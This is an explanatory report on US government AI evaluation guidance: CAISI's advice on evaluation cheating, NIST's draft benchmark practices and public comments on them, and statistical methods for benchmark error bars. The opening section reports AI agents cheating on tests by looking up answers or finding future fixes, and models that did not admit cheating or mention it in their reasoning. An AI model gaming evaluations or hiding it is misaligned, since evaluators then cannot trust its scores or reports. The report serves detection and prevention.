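CAISI's first recommendation was to read the transcripts, using AI reviewers to choose which ones people should look at. It also asked evaluators to share transcripts where they could, or at least to describe their settings and how they had checked for cheating. Public records had already proved useful on SWE-bench Verified, where users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's stored history. Others could then use the records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

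The second was to close loopholes, which often means limiting internet access. CAISI's *4. Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that agents mostly used the internet for legitimate purposes such as installing software, so a test that forbids this may understate what a model can do in real life. CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline, and to let agents in hacking tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites. It also suggested removing leaked answers from the test environment, protecting the files used in scoring, and adding checks that the agent doesn't know about.

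Evaluators should also state the rules clearly and enforce them. CAISI admitted that its instructions had been poor. It had never told models not to look up Cybench answers, and on CVE-Bench it had banned all additional information, including source code that a human researcher would normally read. Under the new CVE-Bench rules, the agent may read the source code, but an attempt fails if it gets the required result without using the specified vulnerability. With clearer instructions, the AI reviewers also raised fewer false alarms.

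The last recommendation was that benchmark creators specify the test conditions, such as whether the agent may go online. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered this only by reading their transcripts. This recommendation needs a standards agency more than the others do, because any evaluator can read its own transcripts, but evaluators have to agree on the conditions for their scores to be comparable.

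CAISI followed up in 2026 by contributing to a paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on how to build and check transcript reviewers. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the paper. By then the problem looked worse, as CyberScoop reported that every model the British institute tested for cheating had tried to cheat on hacking challenges like those in Cybench. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Reviewers therefore have to check what an agent did rather than rely on its account.

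### Questions CAISI left open

In a CAISI post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman treated cheating as part of a wider problem with AI measurement. They wrote that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurement is valid, and listed 21 research questions in three groups. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reprinted the post in January 2026.

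The first group is about validity. A developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark shows only that it correctly answers a certain set of math problems. Keller and colleagues asked how to tell whether a test measures the intended ability, and how well pre-release results predict what happens after release. They also asked when evaluators can trust one AI system to grade another, and whether evaluators can learn more from a model's reasoning or internal activity than from its answers.

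The second group covers interpretation: how to express uncertainty, what human performance to compare a model with, how to rank models fairly and what to report. CAISI's own practice had room to improve, since the scores it published with the Kimi evaluation have no error bars. By May 2026 it was giving margins of error for its overall ratings of models.

The third group covers how to measure AI in real use, including whether it helps people do physical tasks such as laboratory biology, and how to involve users and subject experts in testing.

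In December 2025, CAISI also hosted government testing bodies from several countries, along with companies and technical organizations, in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It then issued a request for information asking the public how to test and secure AI agents and which defenses worked, according to MeriTalk.

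Judging by the list of CAISI's publications kept by NIST, later documents took up about half of the agenda:

| Open question | Later work |
|---|---|
| How to run benchmarks and report the results | NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks |
| How to state uncertainty and compare models | NIST AI 800-3, on statistics for evaluations |
| How to measure AI systems after release | NIST AI 800-4, on current practices and challenges |
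| How much AI helps people do a task, and compared with what | NIST SP 2400-801, draft guidance on uplift |
| How to use AI reviewers reliably | The joint paper on transcript analysis |

No document on the list is devoted to whether tests measure the abilities they are supposed to, how well tests before release predict harm afterwards, how to use a model's internal activity as evidence, or how to involve the public in evaluations.

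## January 2026: draft guidance on running benchmark tests

On January 30, 2026, CAISI published *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), its first guideline since the AI Action Plan. It is an initial public draft and, like NIST's other guidance, is voluntary. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI drew on research at NIST and elsewhere and on its experience evaluating frontier models with American developers. Some of the advice addresses problems CAISI had just found in its own tests, such as models looking up the answers online.

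The draft has nine practices in three parts. The first part covers deciding what to find out and choosing a benchmark, the second covers running the test, and the third covers analyzing and reporting the results. Much of the advice would be familiar to a statistician or a software engineer. The draft is useful mainly because it puts that advice in one place, so readers of a test report can ask whether the evaluator followed it.

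### What the draft covers

CAISI wrote the draft for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems, including developers, outside evaluators and organizations that use the models, such as federal agencies. NIST expected the draft to also help people who only read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists, and invited their comments. But an agency with no technical staff would have trouble applying the practices by itself.

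The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST considers especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), these benchmarks work best on structured tasks with stable answers that a program can check. They work less well when quality is a matter of opinion, the right answer keeps changing, or a person works alongside the model. The draft therefore excludes red teaming and uplift studies, which evaluators need most for the strongest models. CAISI said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later, and in November 2026 NIST opened a draft on uplift for comment.

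CAISI also concentrated on capabilities, or what a model can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's introduction, where CAISI says that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness (a system's ability to keep performing when circumstances change). An evaluator who wants to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it misleads users, has to work out which practices apply.

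### Setting the objective and choosing a benchmark

CAISI first advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Otherwise, they tend to run whatever benchmark is available and decide afterwards what the score means.

The benefits agency that wants a model to summarize disability claims might, for example, have to choose between two models, A and B. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A usable objective would be to choose a model for caseworkers who will read the summary before they open the file, by measuring how often a summary includes every diagnosis in the file. Staff would then know what to count and why it matters, whereas "find the better summarizer" would be too vague.

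The agency should also write down what it is not measuring, such as whether the summaries are readable or lead to better decisions. This advice comes from *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on AI 800-2. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government testing bodies from the United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other members.

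The objective determines which results matter most. CAISI described measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice. In a passage that the Princeton researchers quote, it noted that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". A team testing whether a model can help build a weapon needs to know its best performance, because an attacker can discard the failures. The agency using a model to summarize claims needs to know about the bad summaries, because each one could affect someone's claim.

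The agency asks only about diagnoses, so a program can check the summaries instead of relying on someone's opinion. The International Network warns that automating scoring leads evaluators to favor whatever a machine can score. A summary that listed every diagnosis in one unreadable paragraph would get full marks, so the agency should also have caseworkers read some of the summaries.

CAISI wants evaluators who choose a benchmark to record what it measures, and whether that is the ability they care about or only a stand-in for it. Trusting the benchmark's name is a mistake. *Measuring What Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. It found patterns in what the benchmarks set out to measure, in their tasks and in their scoring that undermined the conclusions people drew from them. For the agency, a benchmark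 of news summaries would be a stand-in, and a benchmark of medical exam questions would be a worse one, because it tests what a model knows and not whether it reads a file carefully.

Evaluators should also consider contamination. The International Network adds that a benchmark is no use for comparing models if it is so easy or so hard that the models all score about the same, and that a benchmark with few questions, or very similar ones, supports only weak conclusions.

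Disability files are confidential, so the agency is unlikely to find a public benchmark made of them. It would probably have to build its own, for example by having caseworkers list the diagnoses in 400 closed cases. Contamination would be unlikely because the files have never been online. But CAISI's practice is about selecting a benchmark, and the International Network doesn't cover how to build one. An agency with an unusual task would therefore get the least help with building its benchmark, which may be the most expensive step.

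### Running the test

The evaluator next designs the protocol for running the test, including the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the model's settings and the scoring. The Princeton researchers list CAISI's four design principles as comparability, external validity (whether the test resembles real use), cost control and performance optimization (drawing out a model's best performance).

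These principles can conflict. Giving both models identical instructions may not make the comparison fair, because a prompt that suits model A may not suit model B. The International Network advises evaluators to always score the models in the same way, but to decide whether the prompts must match based on the purpose of the test. Since the agency will adjust the prompt for whichever model it picks, it should find a good prompt for each. Otherwise it might choose model A only because its staff wrote in a style that A handles well.

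If staff keep rewording a prompt until scores on the test files go up, they may end up with a prompt that works only on those files. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the material into three sets with no overlap: two to five items for trying things out, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand.

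With 400 files, that would leave only about 80 to 120 for the final test, too few for a precise score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The agency could use five files for trying things out, 95 for tuning and 300 for the final test.

It must then choose the settings. According to Smith, CAISI considers internet access an especially consequential choice. The other settings below come from the International Network, which refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for more detail on settings and scoring:

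| Choice | What can go wrong | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | A model looks up answers | Turn it off |
| Reasoning effort, or how much the model works through a problem before answering | A model scores higher because it used more computing time | Use the level it can afford every day, and report it |
| Company hosting the model | The host runs a compressed version or accepts less text at once | Test with the host it would buy from |
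| Safeguards | A model refuses to summarize a file that mentions self-harm | Leave them on and count refusals as failures |
| AI model as scorer | The scorer misjudges some summaries | Have caseworkers check a sample |

The agency also has to decide how many times to run each file. A model can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the host processes requests. A single run might therefore score a model above or below its usual performance. CAISI treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to the Princeton researchers. Running both models five times on 300 files would produce 3,000 summaries and cost $150 at five cents each. Having caseworkers read 400 files to write the answer key would cost far more.

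Before paying for the full test, the agency should run a small trial to look for bugs. If model A keeps missing diagnoses near the end of long files, the model may read long files poorly, or the host may be cutting off the text. Staff who see only the score can't tell such a bug from a weakness in the model. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and to check that a model's results roughly match its published scores. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which CAISI had studied the year before, or evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and measuring evaluation awareness is an open research problem.

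Finally, the agency should label each version of the test and keep full logs of its runs, including the model version, host and settings. If the score drops next year, staff can then check whether the model or the test has changed.

### Analyzing and reporting the results

CAISI recommends that evaluators report a confidence interval or standard error with each score. The International Network's Canadian members give an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED). If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, though. If both answered the same questions, comparing them question by question can still reveal a difference.

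In the draft, CAISI distinguishes two sources of this uncertainty: randomness in the model's answers and chance in which questions ended up in the test. More runs reduce only the first. If the agency happened to pick 300 unusually simple files, running them a thousand times would not make them more representative. CAISI also cautions that the calculation may leave out factors such as prompt format, so the real uncertainty can be larger than the calculated interval indicates. NIST covers these statistics in a separate publication, AI 800-3, which it announced in *New Report*.

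How the agency combines its five runs matters just as much. Suppose that model A misses a diagnosis in the same 30 files every time, while model B has a one-in-ten chance of missing something in any summary it writes:

| What the agency counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete summaries, out of all 1,500 | 90% | 90% |
| Files with at least one complete summary out of five | 90% | 100% |
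| Files with five complete summaries out of five | 90% | 59% |

Model B's 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. The average is the right main score for the agency, because it will make only one summary per claim. But model A may be easier to use. If its 30 failures are all faded scans, staff can send faded scans to a person, whereas any summary from model B could be wrong. Someone testing whether a model can break into a server would care more about the middle row, since an attacker can retry.

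CAISI suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as overall scores, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The agency can't release medical files, but it could follow ISED's advice for sensitive data and describe how it made and checked the test set, perhaps with a few made-up examples. ISED also recommends disclosing any ties between the evaluator and the developer, and links to a template for evaluation reports by CAISI.

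The last practice is to qualify the conclusions. A summary of this test could say, "On 300 closed files, 90% of model A's summaries listed every diagnosis (95% confidence interval 86% to 93%). We did not test whether the summaries improved caseworkers' decisions." That is better than "Model A is 90% accurate on disability claims," which suggests that the model can judge claims. A manager who reads the longer version is less likely to let the model work unsupervised.

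### Reliability as an objective of its own

CAISI accepted comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and asked, among other things, which practices mattered most and what was missing. It did not plan to publish the comments, so the only public ones are those their writers posted. As far as the public record shows, NIST had not replied to any of the comments by early December 2026.

The Princeton researchers praised the draft's structure but wanted it to make reliability an objective alongside capability. They divided reliability into four parts: consistency (whether an agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). An average score measures none of these, so an agent that returns a result in the wrong format counts the same as one that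 deletes a company's database.

The evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. The researchers also reworded instructions without changing the meaning, rearranged data and simulated technical faults. The agents often handled the faults well but struggled with the reworded instructions. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly.

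The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. The answer key for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, contained mistakes, so an agent that was right and confident could appear overconfident. When the researchers kept only the tasks they had verified, almost every agent's predictability score improved. They also had an AI model check the agents' transcripts against a set of rules and found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

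The Princeton researchers point out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an earlier voluntary guide, treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. CAISI had already included repeated runs and tests of prompt sensitivity and of worst-case behavior, so the disagreement is mainly about whether these should be optional. The case for making them standard is strong for the benefits agency, because extra runs cost little and reveal the difference between models A and B. It is weaker for long hacking tests, where five attempts at each task could be expensive. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks.

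The draft guidance also recommends that evaluators say whether a person will check the model's work. According to the draft, an agent with 90% accuracy may be a good assistant but not good enough to act alone.

### Civil rights groups ask for a wider scope

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Common Cause, wanted CAISI to cover discrimination. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the alliance had used the draft to test whether several language models steered homebuyers toward particular neighborhoods by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because even a careful test can miss the worst harm if it measures the wrong thing.

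The groups asked CAISI to recommend testing for two kinds of discrimination recognized in law, in areas such as housing, lending, health care and employment. Disparate treatment means a system gives different answers about people who differ only in a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one demographic group even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. They also wanted evaluators to report results separately for each demographic group.

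Suppose, for example, that 60 of the benefits agency's 300 files belong to immigrants, and that model A's summaries are complete for 45 of those 60 and for 225 of the other 240 claimants. The overall score is still 90%, but it is 75% for immigrants and 94% for everyone else. The agency could calculate this from results it already has, as long as it recorded which claimants were immigrants.

People checking the raw data found made-up information and errors in the prompt template that NFHA's automated scoring had missed. NFHA also found that using an AI model as the scorer is risky, because the developer may retire that model and break the test. The groups therefore wanted evaluators to plan for replacing the scorer and to involve legal and compliance staff as well as engineers. The letter does not include the results of the housing test, so it supports this advice better than any conclusion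 about how often models discriminate.

Some of the groups' other requests don't fit this kind of document. They asked CAISI to "require" certain tests, which voluntary guidance cannot do, and to recommend red teaming, field tests and monitoring after release, which go beyond automated benchmarks. They also asked for government investment in new benchmarks for areas such as housing and criminal justice. That would address the benefits agency's biggest practical problem, the lack of a suitable test, but it requires funding more than guidance. CAISI could more easily meet their request for advice on what to do when a system fails a test. Such advice would help an agency that has measured a 10% failure rate and doesn't know whether to accept it.

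Another commenter, The Box Commons, worried about people who rely on test results without being able to judge them. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) noted that evaluations increasingly inform insurance, certification and regulatory compliance. It asked CAISI to acknowledge these non-technical readers and to treat behavioral safety as a separate area of evaluation.

### Still a draft in December 2026

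NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed. The International Network's July guide links to the January draft, and NIST's list of CAISI news shows no later version. The list is weak evidence because it doesn't clearly show the January draft either, but a final version would probably have been mentioned somewhere. The second draft of AI 800-1 came about six months after the first, and CAISI cites that second draft in AI 800-2.

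The delay matters because the AI Action Plan asked for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations. AI 800-2 is relevant to that request, even though NIST's March slides list it as guidance for frontier developers, because it would help the benefits agency run a sound test and report it honestly. But agencies still have only a draft, and it is unclear whether any has used it to choose a model. CAISI gained a more direct way to reach agencies in March 2026, when it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which helps them buy technology.

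Other governments have used the draft more visibly. In February 2026, NIST said that the International Network's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations reflected CAISI's work, including AI 800-2. The network then finished its guide. Britain's AISI announced it on July 23, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the guide the next day (*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026).

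The International Network names AI 800-2 as the most notable of the documents it built on, and borrows three of CAISI's design principles. Its guide does not cover tests of AI agents. For issues such as how to set up an agent's tools and isolate the agent from other systems, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and three other works, including a protocol by METR. ISED also cites the draft on what evaluators should disclose. The draft is being used, but by a network that CAISI founded and belongs to, so this is little evidence of whether evaluators with no such connection find it helpful.

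## February 2026: what a benchmark score does and does not show

In its January draft guideline, AI 800-2, CAISI advised evaluators to publish an error bar with each score. NIST's next publication, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), is a finished research report on how to calculate one. The report argues that the right error bar depends on what the score is supposed to describe, which evaluators often leave unstated. Three of its six authors had also written CAISI's list of open questions about AI measurement.

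### Two meanings of "70% correct"

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of the questions on a chemistry benchmark. An evaluator may want to know how well the model does on exactly these questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or how well it would do on all the questions that could have been on the test, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. The best estimate of both is usually about 70%, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is much less certain.

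As CAISI had noted in AI 800-2, some of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers and some from the choice of questions. Only the randomness in the answers affects an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed, while both affect an estimate of generalized accuracy.

An invented example shows how much this matters. The benchmark has 200 questions, the model tries each one five times, and 70% of the 1,000 answers are correct. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which for right-or-wrong answers is the share right times the share wrong, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose that 60% of this variance (0.126) lies between questions, because some are harder than others, and 40% (0.084) lies within them, because the model is inconsistent. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance of the average:

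| What the evaluator estimates | Variance of the average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.084 ÷ 1,000 | ±1.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | (0.126 + 0.084 ÷ 5) ÷ 200 | ±5.2 points |
| Neither (all 1,000 answers treated as independent) | 0.21 ÷ 1,000 | ±2.8 points |

In the first row, only the model's inconsistency matters, and averaging over 1,000 answers removes most of it. In the second row, five tries per question reduce the inconsistency, but differences in difficulty between questions are still averaged over only 200 questions.

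The third row is a mistake because it treats repeated answers to the same question as if they were answers to different questions. The margin of 2.8 points would be right for generalized accuracy if the model had answered 1,000 different questions once each. But the evaluator learns much less about the model's knowledge of chemistry from five answers to one question than from answers to five different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from Anthropic, had already warned against pooling repeated answers this way.

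The example also shows that testers can narrow the margin for generalized accuracy more by adding questions than by repeating them. Going from five tries per question to 20 would halve the margin for benchmark accuracy, to 0.9 points, but would reduce the margin for generalized accuracy only from 5.2 to 5.0. Even unlimited tries would leave it at 4.9. Doubling the number of questions instead would reduce it to 3.7.

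Many evaluators run each question once and divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. In the example, that gives a margin of 6.4 points. NIST considers this formula valid for generalized accuracy but finds that it overstates the margin for benchmark accuracy, which would be 4.0 points with one try per question.

### Which accuracy to report

NIST lets evaluators choose, as long as they state their choice. But Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the fixed set of questions is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem in mathematics. In most evaluations, Wang thinks, people care about the ability behind the score.

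Wang is right about most published scores, and certainly about tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests are meant to show what a model could do outside the benchmark, such as break into servers other than the practice ones. But benchmark accuracy also has at least one routine use, checking that a test works. Before CAISI evaluated two Chinese models in 2026, it reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its setup. That check deliberately uses the same questions, so the narrow margin is the right one.

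Benchmark accuracy also takes fewer queries to estimate than generalized accuracy. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats a large benchmark as a fixed population and estimates a model's score on all of it from a well-chosen subset of questions. This method needed up to five times fewer queries than random sampling. The reduction doesn't carry over to generalized accuracy, because even a perfect estimate of the score on the full benchmark doesn't show how the model would do on other questions.

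At least one outside researcher has used NIST's distinction. Costa (2026) examined whether public records of 62 AI systems could support forecasts of progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* cites AI 800-3 on the need to say what quantity a score estimates before fitting a trend to it.

### Comparing two models

Most people read benchmark scores to find out which model is better, and the answer can depend on whether they compare benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. In its own data, NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalized accuracy does not.

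Suppose a second model gets 74% on the same 200 questions, also with five tries each and 60% of the variance between questions. For benchmark accuracy, the four-point gap has a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the second model is better at these questions. For generalized accuracy, combining the two models' separate error bars gives a margin of 7.2 points, which is too wide to tell the models apart.

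That margin is larger than it needs to be, because both models took the same test. If the questions happened to be easy, they were probably easy for both. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each question, then the error bar of the average difference. This reduces the margin more when the models' success rates on individual questions are more closely correlated. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the margin to 5.4 points, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 3.3, small enough to conclude that the second model is better.

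Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models this way and found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Most of the luck in the choice of questions therefore cancels out, and the larger remaining source of error is usually the models' inconsistency from one try to the next. Repeated tries therefore help much more when comparing models than when judging one model alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated that two models must differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to be significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging many tries lowers that threshold to between two and four points.

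CAISI's published tables don't yet make such comparisons easy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5. The figures after the ± appear to be standard errors, so the 95% margins are about twice as large, and the 95% margin on the 4.1-point gap is 4.9 points. CAISI highlighted GPT-5.5 as the top performer on this benchmark, but from these numbers alone, we can't rule out that its lead over GLM-5.2 was luck. Comparing the two models' results question by question might rule that out.

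### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues' main proposal is to analyze scores with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of statistical model that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In their model, whether an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The evaluator estimates both from the full table of which AI models answered which questions correctly.

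Probabilities are awkward to add, because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. The mixed model therefore works with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and an 88% chance has log-odds of 2. In its simplest form, the mixed model is:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ + uⱼ, where uⱼ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

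Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that AI model i answers question j correctly. The first term, θᵢ, estimates the AI model's ability as its log-odds of success on a question of average difficulty. The second, uⱼ, estimates how much easier or harder question j is than average. If θ is 1, the AI model has a 73% chance on an average question, an 88% chance on an easier one where u is 1, and a 27% chance on a harder one where u is −2. The parameter σ estimates how much the questions vary in difficulty.

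Statisticians call uⱼ a random effect because they treat each question's difficulty as a draw from a wider distribution. This lets evaluators use the mixed model to generalize from the test's questions to others that might have been on it. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the AI model's chance of success over the whole bell curve, not just the 200 questions drawn from it.

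An AI model's average chance of answering correctly across all questions usually differs from its chance on a question of average difficulty. If θ is 1 and σ is 2, the first, called generalized accuracy, is about 65% and the second is 73%, because hard questions lower the model's chances more than easy ones raise them. Since ability and accuracy are different quantities, a report should specify which one it gives.

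Other researchers use similar methods. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses a statistical mixed model, with random effects for each question and each of nine subtests, to compare versions of Google's Gemini on 428 questions. UK AISI developed HiBayES, a framework for data with several levels, in which attempts are grouped by question and questions by subject area. UK AISI argues that conventional methods do not account for these levels and can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

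In 2026, CAISI rated models with a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Its formula is the same as the mixed model's, except that it subtracts each question's difficulty instead of adding its easiness. In May, CAISI fitted it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted each model's ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half.

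### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real benchmarks. In the simulations, they set the true accuracy themselves, so they could check whether the error bars contained it. For the real data, they ran 22 frontier models through their developers' online services on three popular benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of the GPQA science test, BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests general knowledge in several languages.

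On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and the simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but their error bars differed more. The usual formula gave the widest error bars, averaging over several tries per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. An evaluator who uses a mixed model can therefore get the same precision from fewer questions, which matters most when each question is expensive to write or run. However, the extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and NIST claims it only when the mixed model describes the data correctly.

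Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond had a higher estimated difficulty for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty ratings, from "hard" undergraduate to expert, hardly predicted difficulty for the models, since the typical question had about the same estimated difficulty at each rating level.

NIST suggested that different questions may be difficult for people and for language models, or that the question writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either would be a problem for the stepwise testing in AI 800-1, because the early tests have to be easier than the harmful task for the model, not just for people. One multiple-choice science test is limited evidence about hacking or laboratory work, but it is a reason to check the order of difficulty on real models before relying on that order.

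Difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. If the strongest models keep missing a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) tests a related idea on nine widely used benchmarks by flagging questions with odd statistics for experts to review. The experts found problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

The mixed model also separates the two kinds of variance in the worked example, which a plain average cannot do. NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more likely to get the same fallacy question right on one try and wrong on the next, while their success on the penguin problems differed more from one question to another.

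A developer should therefore respond differently to the two scores of 83%. To improve results on the penguin problems, the developer should look for what the failed questions have in common. On the fallacies, asking each question several times and taking the most common answer is more likely to help. The two claim-summarizing models that the benefits agency compared differed in the same way, but with the mixed model, an evaluator can detect the difference without reading through the failures.

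### When the mixed model is wrong

A mixed model can give narrow error bars around a wrong answer if its assumptions don't fit the data. The simplest version assumes that AI models differ only in overall ability and that each question's difficulty is the same for all of them. If an AI model is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking, a single ability score doesn't describe either skill accurately. CAISI addressed this in July by fitting a separate statistical model to its hacking tests. GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model at hacking.

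The formula above also leaves out guessing. In it, the chance of success on a very hard question falls toward zero, but a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right on a multiple-choice test with four options. An evaluator can add a term for guessing, but must then estimate more from the same data. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of a mixed model's assumptions against the results, which is an advantage over a plain average, where the assumptions usually go unstated.

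Estimates also get worse when the benchmark becomes too easy. GPT-5.5 missed only about nine questions on GPQA-Diamond, so its results give little information about which of the other questions are harder. NIST's chemistry findings come from the 22 models it tested, and newer models might not show the same pattern.

Both NIST and CAISI also tested few AI models. NIST had 22 and CAISI had 35, while psychologists usually fit these methods to thousands of test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six real benchmarks. The traditional fitting methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. This is a bigger concern for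 CAISI's ratings and NIST's difficulty estimates than for NIST's generalized accuracy, which a simple average can confirm.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether language models form a "population" at all, because new models keep replacing old ones and developers choose which results to report. It also warns that a supposed measure of ability may partly reflect something else, such as model size.

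Wang is also skeptical of item response theory because models can answer inconsistently. When they do, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, and evaluators can't tell whether a strange result comes from a bad question or from chance. NIST's approach partly addresses this by estimating the inconsistency from repeated tries. But CAISI's ratings combine many benchmarks, including long tasks that are expensive to repeat.

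*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, raises a further objection, which is that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores under item response theory. This happens in versions of the theory that give more weight to questions that better separate strong models from weak ones. CAISI avoided this problem by choosing the simplest version, in which questions differ only in difficulty. Two models with the same number of correct answers on the same equally weighted questions then get the same ability score.

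### Small benchmarks

The usual error bar can be unreliable when a test has few questions, even if the formula is correct. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages follow a bell curve only when there is plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of evaluation results and found that these error bars were generally too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions.

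The formula gives an uncertainty of zero when a model answers every question correctly. CAISI's July table lists GPT-5.5's score on a 30-question mathematics benchmark as 100.0 ± 0.0. Taken literally, this means the model could never miss a question of this kind. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this error, or a Bayesian method, which starts from an explicit assumption about how likely each possible accuracy is. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

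The same problem is more dangerous at the bottom of the scale. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a test of weapons knowledge, the usual formula gives 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. A developer who published only the first result would overstate the model's safety.

### Are the questions a fair sample?

Generalized accuracy makes sense only if the questions are a fair sample of some wider set. Miller imagines them as random draws from an infinite supply of similar questions, but few benchmark creators draw questions at random. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 27% of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used at least some questions chosen because they were convenient to collect. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

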